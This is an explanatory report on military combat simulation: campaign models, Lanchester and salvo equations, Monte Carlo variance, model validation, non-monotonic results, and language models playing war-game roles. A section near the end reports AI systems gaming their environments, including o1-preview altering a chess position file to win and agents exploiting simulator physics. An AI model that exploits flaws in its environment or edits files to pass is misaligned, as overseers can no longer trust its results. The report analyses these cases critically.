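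| Campaign | Weeks or months of war across a whole region | STORM, JICM |

ALARM and BRAWLER both appear in *Models and Tools*, a catalogue from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, is more a toolkit for building models than a finished model, and analysts also use it for engineering and engagement questions. They assemble each aircraft, ship or satellite from sensors, weapons and "movers", according to *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022), a handout from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Each platform acts on what it has detected and tracked, so two pilots in the same raid may place the enemy in different locations. Developers can add their own parts as plug-ins (DSIAC, 2023). The government owns AFSIM, and officials interviewed by GAO favoured government ownership.

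Gallagher, Comar and Sturgeon (2024), in *BEAM*, name STORM and JICM as the predominant simulations of whole campaigns. Both track combat units and platforms through a war, and an analyst might use either to estimate how many ships survive or when one side controls the air. *The Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM)*, a sheet from the contractor SPA, lists finding the right size for a force and exploring courses of action among the model's uses.

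*JICM 3.0* (Fox and Jones, 1998) describes RAND's Joint Integrated Contingency Model (JICM) as a global analysis and war gaming system. The Dupuy Institute (2018) reported that the US Army's analysis centre has combined JICM with C-WAM, an old-fashioned board game. People play the game with brigades as their pieces, and the centre feeds the results into JICM. For battle losses, the centre uses its own programs COSAGE and ATCAL. COSAGE simulates sample battles in detail, and ATCAL uses the results to estimate losses in larger battles.

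Passing results from a detailed model to a coarser one can lose important information about how outcomes depend on shared conditions. Suppose an engagement model finds that Blue's anti-ship missile hits 45% of the time in clear weather and 15% in heavy rain, and that both are equally common. A campaign model with a single entry for the missile would use 30%. But all 60 missiles fly on the same day in the same weather, so Blue scores about 27 hits if the day is clear and about 9 if it rains, and almost never the 18 expected from the average. Even with no difficulty finding Red's ships, Blue would hold the island about half the time, rather than the 84% that the single entry gives.

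Coarser models are still useful because changing a detailed campaign model and testing the effect can take months. Gallagher and colleagues built BEAM, which runs a campaign in about 15 minutes on a laptop. It tracks how many assets of each type are probably left in each large region, without representing individual ships or exact positions, and looks up the likely losses in a database of nearly a million missions. Its developers sensibly recommend using it to search through many strategies and then checking the interesting ones in a detailed campaign model.

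### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which both sides fire continuously. M. Osipov had published similar work in Russia the year before. According to Morgan and colleagues, modellers around the world still regularly build extensions of Lanchester's ideas into campaign simulations.

Let *A* and *B* be the number of units that each side still has. Let *a* be the number of B's units that one of A's units knocks out per hour, and *b* the number of A's units that one of B's knocks out. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how effective each of them is:

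d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives d*A*/d*B* = *bB*/*aA*, or

*aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*

Integrating from the starting strengths *A*₀ and *B*₀ to any later moment gives Lanchester's square law:

*a*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *b*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

To find how many units A has left when it has destroyed B, set *B* to zero:

*A* = √(*A*₀² − (*b*/*a*)*B*₀²)

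If A has 1,000 tanks, B has 800, and the tanks are equally effective, A wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 left. A loses 400 tanks and B loses all 800, although A started with only 25% more.

An hour-by-hour calculation shows why. If each tank knocks out an enemy tank every ten hours on average, B loses about 100 tanks in the first hour and A loses about 80, leaving A with 920 and B with 700. In the second hour, B loses another 92, but its 700 remaining tanks knock out only 70 of A's. A's numerical advantage has now grown from 1.25:1 to about 1.4:1, and it keeps growing until B has no tanks left after about 11 hours.

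If B's tanks are 1.25 times as effective as A's, A still wins with about 447 left, even though the two sides are equal when numbers are multiplied by effectiveness. To draw, B needs (1,000/800)² ≈ 1.56 times A's effectiveness. At 1.6 times, B wins with about 122 left.

Under this law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so keeping it together is a large advantage. If B sends its 800 tanks forward in two groups of 400, one after the other, and the tanks on both sides are again equally effective, A has about 917 tanks left after beating the first group and about 825 after beating the second, compared with 600 if it had fought all 800 at once.

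The square law holds only under fairly strict conditions:

- Every unit can see the enemy, is within range and keeps firing.
- Units aim at particular targets, and switch immediately to a new one when they destroy the old one.
- A shot knocks out at most one enemy, which excludes heavy artillery and nuclear weapons.
- *a* and *b* stay the same throughout, and neither side gets reinforcements or runs short of ammunition.
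- Both sides fight until one of them has nothing left.

A narrow mountain pass breaks the first condition. If only 300 tanks a side can get into it, A's other 700 contribute nothing until somebody in front of them is out of the way. Ancient battles were often like this, with soldiers fighting one opponent at a time, and Lanchester gave them a separate linear law:

*a*(*A*₀ − *A*) = *b*(*B*₀ − *B*)

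Here the two sides lose units in a fixed ratio, and extra numbers only provide replacements. The same law covers unaimed fire into an area, such as shelling a wood where the enemy is hiding. A larger force has more guns but also offers more targets, and the two effects cancel out.

| Effectiveness of B's units compared with A's | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A wins with 600 left | A wins with 200 left |
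| 1.25 times | A wins with 447 left | Both sides destroy each other |
| 1.6 times | B wins with 122 left | B wins with 175 left |

If B's tanks are 1.25 times as effective as A's, the same forces produce a clear victory under one law and mutual destruction under the other. Someone has to judge which law suits the terrain and the weapons before the program runs, and a sponsor who sees only the result may never learn that anyone made this choice.

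### Hughes's salvo equation

Lanchester's equations suit guns, which fire many rounds that each have a small chance of hitting. A modern warship fires a handful of missiles at once, and one or two hits can put another ship out of action. The target can also shoot missiles down, which it can't do with bullets. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) describes missile combat between ships as an exchange of "pulses of combat power".

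Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote a pair of equations for such exchanges. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, uses slightly different letters, but B's losses from one salvo come to

ships out of action = (*mA* − *dB*)/*h*

where *A* is the number of attacking ships, *m* the well-aimed missiles that each one fires, *B* the number of defending ships, *d* the missiles that each defender stops, and *h* the hits needed to put one defender out of action. The answer can't be less than zero or more than *B*. A matching equation gives A's losses from B's salvo. Hughes counts ships out of action because a ship that can't fight is no longer a threat, and sinking it takes two to four times as much ordnance.

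Suppose side A's three ships each fire four missiles at side B's four ships. Each defender stops two missiles and is out of action after two hits. Of the 12 missiles, the defenders stop 8, the other 4 hit, and B loses 4/2 = 2 ships. If each defender stops three missiles, they stop all 12 and B loses nothing. If each stops only one, 8 missiles hit and B loses all four ships.

A difference of one interception per ship therefore changes the loss of half the force to either no loss or complete destruction. Hughes called such situations unstable, and found that they become more likely as ships gain firepower without getting harder to disable. He thought the US Navy had neglected toughness since the atomic bomb made armour look pointless. In the worst case above, B would lose two ships instead of four if each ship could take four hits. Toughness also works even when the admiral has made a mistake.

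Hughes compares designs of equal cost by dividing the fraction of B's force lost by the fraction of A's force lost. If A loses one of its three ships while disabling two of B's four, the ratio is (2/4)/(1/3) = 1.5, in A's favour. He also found that having more ships is the most consistent advantage. If A has twice as many ships as B, each of B's ships needs twice the striking power, defensive power and staying power to make the exchange even.

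The equation leaves out the range of the missiles, and its figure for "well-aimed" missiles depends on many things, including scouting. If poor scouting leaves only 8 of the 12 missiles well aimed, B's ships stop all 8 and B loses nothing. The equation also pools the defences, as though every ship could protect every other. Suppose each ship can stop three missiles but can defend only itself. A can then send all 12 at two of the ships, which stop 6 between them and take 6 hits, more than the 4 needed to disable both. B loses half its force, although the equation gives no losses.

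This matters for fleets that spread out to avoid attack. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* applies the equations to such fleets, and Wills (2022) calls them a standard method of understanding cruise-missile combat. The equations are deservedly popular for thinking about ship design, but an analyst who uses them for a particular battle should first determine which ships can defend each other.

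### Random draws and Monte Carlo runs

In the first salvo example, the defenders stop exactly 8 of the 12 missiles every time. Real defences would stop more on some days than on others. Analysts account for this variation with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the battle many times and picks the outcomes of uncertain events at random.

Suppose each missile has a two-in-three chance of being stopped, which still makes 8 out of 12 on average. For each missile, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.667, the defenders stop it, and otherwise it hits. After 12 draws, the program counts the hits, takes one ship out of action for every two, and starts again. Over many runs, the results settle down to this:

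| Ships that B loses | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One | 34% |
| Two | 43% |
| Three | 16% |
| Four | 2% |

B loses about 1.7 ships on average. But if B needs at least two ships afterwards to protect a convoy, the average is of little use to the planner, who mainly needs to know that B loses three or four ships in 18% of runs.

Seymour measured the spread in STORM's results with an unclassified training scenario, an invented modern war in the Mediterranean between Carthage and its allies (Blue) and a "Swiss Empire" (Red). He ran it 110 times, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws. Blue began with 71 ships and finished with between 46 and 63. It achieved air supremacy in 82 runs, between day 12 and day 20. In the other 28, a plan to land troops only after Blue had air supremacy could not have gone ahead.

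Carrier losses in the same scenario are an even clearer example of how widely results can vary around an average. In 50 runs that Morgan and colleagues present, Blue lost an average of 1.6 aircraft carriers, but it lost none in 7 runs and three in 11.

Armstrong (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, adds chance to Hughes's equations. In one example, two identical fleets of six ships exchange fire. Each ship fires four missiles, stops two incoming missiles and is disabled by two hits, so under the original equations the fleets destroy each other in one exchange. When hits, interceptions and the damage from each hit vary randomly, a fleet has some strength left in nearly half of the exchanges. Armstrong advises the stronger side to fight where the outcome is most predictable, and the weaker side to look for uncertainty and hope for luck.

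Some analysts prefer models without random draws, which are much faster because they need only one run. They argue that a good central estimate is enough for many purposes. STORM's developers suggested to Seymour that such a model merely confirms the analyst's intuition, since he can adjust the inputs until he gets the result he wants. But STORM has many adjustable inputs too. An analyst who favours a particular ship can raise its hit rate just as easily in STORM, and the results will then include a range of outcomes that makes them look credible.

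The margin of error on a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs. In the salvo example, 100 runs would estimate the 18% to within about 7 percentage points either way, and 10,000 runs to within less than 1 point. Because a large run of STORM can take hours, Navy analysts used to settle on 30 runs, a number that textbooks often recommend. With 30 runs, an estimated 75% chance of air supremacy has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. STORM's newer software can keep adding runs until the margin is as small as the analyst asked for.

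Running the model more times does not correct a wrong input. Suppose the true chance of stopping a missile is one in two, but the model uses a higher figure because the tests were too easy or an enemy falsified the data. With the true figure, B loses three or four ships 61% of the time. A million runs with the higher figure would still give 18%, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Varying the doubtful inputs as well as the random seed helps, and Morgan and colleagues recommend large designed experiments for this, though these can explore only the range of values that somebody thought plausible.

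### What the models usually leave out

Under the square law, a tank crew shoots as well after seeing most of its side destroyed as it did in the first hour. Some modellers have added multipliers for morale, leadership and training. These are easy to program, but nobody can test an enemy's morale on a range the way they can test a missile.

The effect of surprise is easy to calculate, but an analyst can't know beforehand who will surprise whom. In the salvo example, a fleet that doesn't see the attack coming stops none of the 12 missiles and loses all four ships, no matter how good its defences are. Hughes concluded from problems like this that a combat simulation has little or no predictive power, however detailed it is. He is right about the outcome of a particular battle, but his argument is weaker for questions such as whether a port can unload enough fuel, because Blue already knows most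 of the inputs.

Analysts usually represent politics as a setting they choose. In BEAM, for example, they can remove access to an ally's ports and airfields and see how the campaign suffers. The result is useful, but BEAM doesn't model the ally's government, which would decide whether to close them.

Simulated commanders also adapt less than real ones. STORM's follow rules that people agreed on before the run. BEAM's adapt more, since each side updates its estimate of the other's strategy every simulated day and adjusts its missions in response. Each side can still choose only from the missions in the database, so Red can switch from bombing airfields to bombing ports, but it can't have its coastguard inspect every ship.

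The decision to stop fighting can reverse a result. In the earlier battle of 1,000 tanks against 800, with equal effectiveness, A wins with 600 left if both sides fight to the end. Suppose instead that B's commander will withdraw after losing 30% of her force, and A's after losing 15%, because his government won't accept more. A reaches its limit first, when it has 850 tanks and B has 602, so A withdraws and B holds the ground. Only the withdrawal limits have changed, and an analyst is likely to have far less evidence for those than for anything about the tanks.

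## Checking whether a combat model can be trusted

A program that makes a general withdraw after losing 15% of his tanks may work exactly as its author intended and still misrepresent how a real general would behave. It may also be good enough for one study but misleading in the next. US defence rules set separate checks for whether a model works as intended, whether it represents reality accurately, and whether it suits a particular use.

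### Verification, validation and accreditation

The current rules are in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification means checking that the program matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation means finding out how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation means an official certifies that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

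Seymour's mistake, which gave more than a third of the ships negative repair times, shows how verification differs from validation. A program that drew repair times from exactly the distribution he described would pass verification. The model would still fail validation, because an analyst who compared the output with a shipyard's records would see that real repair times are never negative.

The "specific intended use" is a detailed statement of the problem, how people will apply the model, and what kind of output they want. Suppose Blue's officials accredit a model for comparing two anti-ship missiles, and the model gives both a 40% chance of hitting when the true figure is 30%. The comparison may still be valid, because the error is the same for both missiles. But if another office used the same model to decide how many missiles to buy for an average of 15 hits, it would order 38 when Blue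 needs 50. Calling a model "accredited" therefore means little unless the intended use is also stated.

The department also requires a record of the model's version, the sources and dates of its data, its assumptions and limitations, and who approved it. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces properly, and each service has the final say on its own forces. The services know their own equipment best, but this means that the Navy, for example, judges how well a simulated destroyer performs in a study that may determine how many destroyers it gets. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers models used to test weapons.

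### The "base of sand"

Validating a combat model requires evidence to compare it with, and there is surprisingly little evidence about combat. For this reason, Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, called the Pentagon's whole approach to combat models "fatally flawed". Their paper grew out of a December 1989 workshop at RAND, where all the participants had built and used military models. Davis and Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon was enthusiastic about faster computers, networks and displays but spent very little on finding out whether the models' assumptions about combat were true.

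In some of their examples, an office might approve a new model because it produced the same results as the old one but faster, or because its results matched the most senior officer's impressions. Sponsors also liked detail, which multiplied the inputs that nobody had measured, and some detailed models predicted losses far higher than any army has ever suffered. Command, tactics and surprise were hidden in the models' data files, so officers in large war games "learned" that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers.

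In 1989, NATO wanted to know how far it could cut its forces in Europe before they became too thin to hold a line. Analysts gave answers ranging from 15 to 45 divisions, and at first did not mention the uncertainty or their disagreement.

The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) recounts that a RAND analyst had already called in 1975 for moving talent from building models to collecting evidence, and that GAO had written in 1980 that the scientific understanding of conventional war was relatively primitive. Davis and Blumenthal proposed an Office of Military Science that would pay for historical research, publish comparisons of models and make disagreements public. They did not want it to certify models centrally, because they expected that to cause "bureaucratic mischief".

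People who read Davis and Blumenthal's draft objected that it left out the good work modellers were doing. Davis and Blumenthal agreed that there was plenty, but kept their argument. The dispute continued in 2018, when three analysts from the US Army's analysis centre published an article in the journal Phalanx. According to the Dupuy Institute, which wrote a reply, the article was partly a rebuttal of its 2017 piece. Modellers can reasonably argue that engineers can measure a gun's range and a tank's armour, that no recent war closely resembles the one being planned for, and that analysts who waited for perfect evidence would never give any advice.

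Some things have improved since 1991. In 1996 historians added a day-by-day database of the Second World War battle of Kursk to the existing one for the Ardennes. Analysts who once tried three assumptions can now test thousands by computer. The 2024 rules recommend quantifying a model's uncertainty and tie approval to a particular use, which is close to what Davis and Blumenthal wanted.

The evidence itself has improved much less. The Army did test one of its campaign models, CEM, against the Ardennes data, but the Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) calls this one of the few actual validations ever done. The Army's analysts no longer use CEM, and according to the institute nobody has used the Kursk database to validate a campaign model at all. (The institute builds and sells this kind of research, so it has an interest in saying so, but the list of counterexamples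 is short.)

### How adding troops can lose a battle

Even with perfect data, a combat model can behave strangely, giving a side a worse result when it has more troops and nothing else has changed. Mathematicians call such a relationship non-monotonic. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, showed that this can happen repeatedly in a very simple combat model with no random draws.

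The cause is decisions that depend on the state of the battle. An invented example is small enough to check by hand. Red has 1,000 troops. Each hour, Blue loses troops equal to 5% of Red's current number, and Red loses troops equal to 10% of Blue's. Blue calls up a reserve of 300 as soon as Red outnumbers it by two to one, and the reserve arrives three hours later. Either side withdraws if it falls below 70% of its starting strength. The program subtracts losses first, then checks for withdrawals, then adds any reserve.

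| Hour | Blue starts with 500 | Blue starts with 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500, calls the reserve | 520 |
| 1 | 450 | 470, calls the reserve |
| 2 | 403 | 423 |
| 3 | 357, rising to 657 with the reserve | 378 |
| 4 | 614 | 335, withdraws |
| 5 | 574 | |
| 6 | 537, Red withdraws | |

With 500 troops, Blue is outnumbered two to one from the start, so it calls for the reserve at once and wins. With 520, it is slightly too strong to call for help immediately. It calls an hour later, and by the time the reserve arrives, Blue has fallen below its limit of 364 troops and withdrawn, so starting with 20 more soldiers makes it lose. Blue also loses if it starts with 400 troops, and with 800 it wins without the reserve. The result therefore goes from loss to win to loss to win as Blue's starting strength increases.

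Dewar and colleagues' model has the same features, with reserves for both sides. *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models* (Vinyard, 2001) gives the model's full rules and reports rerunning it for 69,451 combinations of starting strengths. When Blue starts with 900 troops, the model is well behaved, and Red wins once it has about 2,800. When Blue starts with 450 and Red's strength rises from 700 to 1,800, the winner changes back and forth many times. This sensitivity to tiny changes in the starting values is called chaos.

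This matters most for comparing plans. Modellers often concede that they can't predict how a war will end, but claim that they can tell which of two plans is better. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the later journal version, points out that this claim needs a monotonic model. If one plan leaves 20 soldiers behind to guard a port and the other brings them along, the first does better in the invented model above. A staff officer asked to explain the result could probably think of a reason, but it would be unrelated to why the model produced that result.

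Dewar's paper set off years of argument, which Vinyard summarises. One critic, Cooper, showed that the reversals disappeared from the model if commanders counted their reserves when deciding whether to withdraw. This works in the example too. With 520 troops and 300 more about to arrive, Blue stays, and Red withdraws in the sixth hour. A sensible commander would also count reserves, so the simple model was partly a bad model of command. But correcting one rule is easy in a model that has only a handful. In 2000, analysts reported reversals in VIC, a large model used by the US Army, and found nothing wrong with the code or the data when they looked more closely.

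Others proposed making the decision points or the loss rates random. Lucas (1997) found in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that the effect depends heavily on where the randomness goes and how much there is. Vinyard's results were similar. Random loss rates greatly reduced the reversals, while some other choices made them worse than in the original model. He also searched other parts of the model and found reversals in 78 of the 144 maps of results he drew. An analyst can therefore do a simple check for reversals by running a plan again with slightly more and slightly fewer troops. If the winner changes and then changes back, the analyst can't use the model to rank plans that differ by so little.

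### Testing the equations on real battles

Lanchester's square law, in which a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, got its best-known test from the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, added a term for the troops still landing:

d*M*/d*t* = *P*(*t*) − *AN*

d*N*/d*t* = −*BM*

Here *M* is the number of American troops, *N* the number of Japanese, *P*(*t*) the rate at which Americans came ashore, and *A* and *B* each side's losses per opponent per day. Engel knew how many Americans had landed and how many became casualties each day, and that the Japanese had received no reinforcements. He concluded that the equations applied.

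In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, Stymfal (2022) repeated the test with a modern computer. With Engel's values of 0.0544 for *A* and 0.0106 for *B*, the 21,500 defenders would have caused about 1,170 American casualties a day at the start. The calculated American troop numbers matched the real ones very closely over 36 days, with an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit. An earlier reexamination, *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, found that corrected data also fitted closely.

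However, other laws also fitted. The linear law scored 0.903, and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, scored 0.941. An analyst who can choose two numbers freely can easily match a line that falls smoothly for a month. Engel also had no daily count of the Japanese, so he had to calculate one from the equations. When Stymfal worked out *A* separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although the law treats it as constant.

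Iwo Jima was an unusually favourable case because one side was trapped on an island and fought nearly to the last man. In *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, Hartley and Helmbold (1995) examined the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War and found that the data did not fit a square law with constant loss rates. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) examined the fighting that followed Germany's attack on American forces in the winter of 1944–45. It used data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

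Modelling Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, proved similarly difficult. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, tested the equations on the new database. In related work, Dinges and Lucas counted only the troops fighting each day and found that the linear law fit best, with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the square law. These figures aren't directly comparable with Iwo Jima's, because daily losses fluctuate and are much harder to match than a running total of troops.

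Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, concluded that no basic Lanchester law fits either battle particularly well or consistently fits better than the others. They add that it doesn't matter which law an analyst uses, because each gives about the same result with the right loss rates. That is true after a battle, when the analyst can choose rates to match what happened. Before a battle, the analyst has to guess the rates, and the same guess can give a clear victory under one law and mutual destruction under the other, as it did in the example of 1,000 tanks against 800.

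### Forecasts for Kuwait and Kyiv

In December 1990, a month before the United States and its allies went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used his own computer model to estimate that very roughly 1,000 to 4,000 Americans would die. In January, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in the Chicago Tribune that the United States would win decisively, within a week on the ground and with fewer than 1,000 killed. The Dupuy Institute cites both forecasts in its writing on combat models. The ground offensive lasted 100 hours, and just under 150 Americans died in battle in the whole war.

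The models caused part of the failure. Davis and Blumenthal report that in November 1990 most combat models in use dealt almost exclusively with American forces on the defensive, because analysts had built them for a Soviet attack on Germany. The models could not show in detail how bombers and tactical aircraft might best support an attack on the Iraqi army.

But people also overrated the Iraqis, who had just fought Iran for eight years and had a great many tanks. Under the square law, predicted losses depend heavily on how effective the enemy is assumed to be. In the earlier battle of 1,000 tanks against 800 equally effective ones, the larger side lost 400. If the 800 are only a tenth as effective, because their crews can't see as far or don't want to fight, the same equation predicts that the larger side loses about 33.

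In early February 2022, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. The United States correctly warned that Russia would invade, but Kyiv held, and by early April Russia had pulled its troops out of northern Ukraine. The public record doesn't show how far a combat model contributed to the 72-hour estimate, so the error can't fairly be attributed to one.

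The clearest error was again about people, and a better equation for losses would not have prevented it. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told senators in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, and that this had been a bad assessment. His agency has the final say on how American models represent foreign forces.

Russia's plan is harder to classify. It sent columns towards Kyiv by several routes, apparently expecting the government to collapse, and many units had little time to prepare. Analysts normally give Red a plan that a competent staff would choose, partly out of caution and partly because they are reluctant to tell a general that the enemy will blunder. If a model had Russia attacking sensibly, the mistake would be in the model's rules, but it would be there because of somebody's judgement.

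Rerunning an old forecast with what is known now would help separate errors in the inputs from errors in the model. If the model then gives roughly the right answer, people chose the wrong inputs. If it is still far off, the model needs repair. This check should be routine, since it takes little work compared with building a new model.

### Looking for plans that hold up

When nobody can know the enemy's morale or the accuracy of its missiles, an analyst can run the model across the whole range of plausible values instead of assuming a single value for each. Analysts use this method, called exploratory analysis, to look for plans that do acceptably well in most conditions and for the conditions in which those plans fail. As early as 1991, Davis and Blumenthal recommended treating models more as ways to explore and less as "answer machines".

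In an example with invented numbers, Blue must choose between concrete shelters and scattered airstrips for its 48 fighters, and needs 20 ready to fly the morning after an attack. In the shelters, Red destroys 70% of the fighters if its missiles are accurate and 20% if they aren't. At the airstrips, 90% survive whether or not the missiles are accurate, but only 80% of the survivors can fly if fuel gets through, and 30% if it doesn't. The table gives the number ready to fly in each case.

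| Conditions | Shelters | Airstrips | Half in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate missiles, fuel arrives | 14 | 35 | 24 |
| Accurate missiles, no fuel | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Inaccurate missiles, fuel arrives | 38 | 35 | 36 |
| Inaccurate missiles, no fuel | 38 | 13 | 26 |

Shelters have the best average, about 26 fighters, so a staff that reported only averages would recommend them, even though they fail whenever Red's missiles are accurate. Splitting the force has a slightly lower average but fails in only one of the four rows. Nobody has said how likely each row is, so this doesn't mean splitting has a 75% chance of success. Blue never falls below 35 fighters at the airstrips if the fuel arrives, so strengthening the bridge on the road to them could be more useful than further argument about missiles.

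A real model has too many inputs for every combination of settings to be tested. Vinyard calculated that testing every combination of just two settings for each of the 18 inputs in Dewar's small model, with enough repeats to average out the random draws, would have taken a desktop computer of the time about 249 years. He instead ran a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, a method called a fractional factorial experiment. He searched separately for reversals using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal bands and picks the runs so that every band of every input appears once.

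Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, argues for facing uncertainty from the outset and for including "soft" factors such as morale, even though critics think this makes a study less rigorous. His case is stronger, because leaving morale out of a model amounts to assuming that it has no effect. Davis also admits that his advice goes against common practice in organisations. They avoid it because a budget office asks for one number, and a rival service can quote the unfavourable results from a table of conditions.

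### AI that learns the simulator's mistakes

Developers can train an AI inside a combat simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. It may play millions of battles, searching the simulation more thoroughly than any human analyst does. It learns to exploit errors in the simulation as readily as it learns good tactics, because both raise the score.

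In the example with the reserve, a program that could choose how many troops to send would soon find that sending 500 works better than sending 520. It might then leave 20 soldiers behind in every battle. An officer could spot this trick in a model with five rules, but might mistake it for an original insight in a model with 150 input files, especially if the AI's other advice was good.

The documented cases come mostly from outside defence. In 2019 OpenAI trained software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and some learned to ride on top of boxes because of a quirk in its physics. In 2025 Palisade Research told language models to beat a strong chess program, and in some games OpenAI's o1-preview altered the file that stored the position instead of playing better moves. That model hadn't been trained in the chess environment, so the problem can arise without millions of practice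 games.

The nearest military example, a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is milder. An AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. It relied on close head-on gun attacks, which US pilots are not allowed to practise because of the collision risk, and the simulator gave it perfect information about its opponent's position. Some of its skill was real, but nobody could tell from the simulator how much would carry over to an aircraft with ordinary sensors and a pilot who wanted to survive. DARPA did later fly AI-controlled jets.

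Developers can reduce the risk of an AI exploiting flaws in the simulator by varying its physics and rules during training, so that a trick that depends on one exact value stops working. They can also run the finished AI in a second simulator built by different people, though this check is weaker if both simulators took their hit rates from the same source. Pilots or staff officers can also watch the highest-scoring battles. This is slow, but people notice absurdities that no one thought to test for.

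### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer rarely has time to inspect the program. These questions need only a conversation with the analysts and a look at their records.

- What use did an official accredit this version of the model for, and is the present study that use?
- Which five inputs matter most, and did each come from combat, a test, another model or somebody's opinion? How old is it?
- Has anyone compared the model with a battle or exercise that its builders had not already used to adjust it?
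- What happens if each side has 5% more or fewer troops? If the winner changes and changes back, ask to see the rules for reserves and withdrawals.
- What would have to be true for the recommended plan to lose? The analysts should be able to name a condition, and an intelligence officer should be able to say whether it is plausible.
- Why does each side stop fighting when it does?
- Who wrote Red's plan, and did they try a foolish one as well as a clever one?
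- Has another office studied the same question? If its answer differs, somebody should explain the difference before either answer goes further.
- If an AI found the plan, can an officer explain why it works without mentioning the simulator?

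## Using language models as players and measuring escalation

In the 1980s, RAND analysts wrote rule-based Soviet and American players, which they called "agents". A rule might make the Soviet agent offer a ceasefire if its offensive had stalled and the United States had used a nuclear weapon. Because nobody could be sure how Soviet leaders would behave, the analysts wrote several versions of each side with different attitudes to risk, and nicknamed them Ivans and Sams. If an Ivan did something odd, an analyst could look up the rule responsible and argue with the person who wrote it, but an Ivan could never do anything the analysts hadn't thought of.

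A language model can respond to almost any situation, including a coastguard inspection that no one planned for. But nobody can look up the rule behind its choice, and its stated reasons may leave out what affected the answer. Researchers therefore have to run many games and count what happens. Most have focused on escalation, because a player that starts nuclear wars too readily is a poor stand-in for Red and would be a dangerous adviser to Blue.

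Some AI opponents use methods other than language models to choose their moves. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps announced Mindgame, an online tournament that pits service members, government civilians and defence contractors against an AI from the company Strategy Robot. The organisers scheduled play from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in simulations that include drone swarms and carrier groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*). The AI uses computational game theory to look for plans that work even when the other side also chooses well. A language model only helps the players review their games afterwards. The tournament should show whether this AI can beat people, but even if it wins, it may play very differently from a real Red commander.

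### How to set up a language-model player

If Blue's staff wants a language model to play Red in the island game, someone must make at least six choices, each of which can skew the result.

| Part | In the island game | How it can tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The leader of Red, a large coastal state | A model is likely to gamble if the prompt describes a gambler |
| Goal | Control the island within a month | Without a goal, Red may be content to wait |
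| Memory | A summary of the last five turns | If the summary omits Blue's peace offer, Red can't take it up |
| Permitted moves | A list of 20 actions, or free text | Red can't inspect ships if the list has no such action |
| Adjudicator | A combat model, a person or a second language model | Rulings that favour attackers reward attacks |
| Escalation score | Points for each move | The points decide which model looks dangerous |

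On each turn, an ordinary program sends the model a prompt containing the role, the goal, the memory and the permitted moves. The program checks that the reply contains a permitted move, passes the move to the adjudicator, adds the result to the memory and starts again. The model has no record of earlier turns except what the program includes in the prompt.

Scoring escalation involves a good deal of judgement. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave each move a number of points, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. When the points are added up, a nation that made 30 peace offers and launched one nuclear attack would score zero, the same as a nation that did nothing.

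Averages can mislead in a similar way. A model that launches a nuclear attack in one run out of 20 and otherwise does nothing averages 3 points, so it looks less dangerous than a model that makes a single mild threat worth 4 points in every run. A useful report therefore gives the frequency of the worst moves as well as the average score.

### The experiments of 2024

Rivera and colleagues tested five models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In each game, one model played all eight nations, each with its own history and objectives. The nations chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, and another language model described the consequences. The games started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each set-up ten times.

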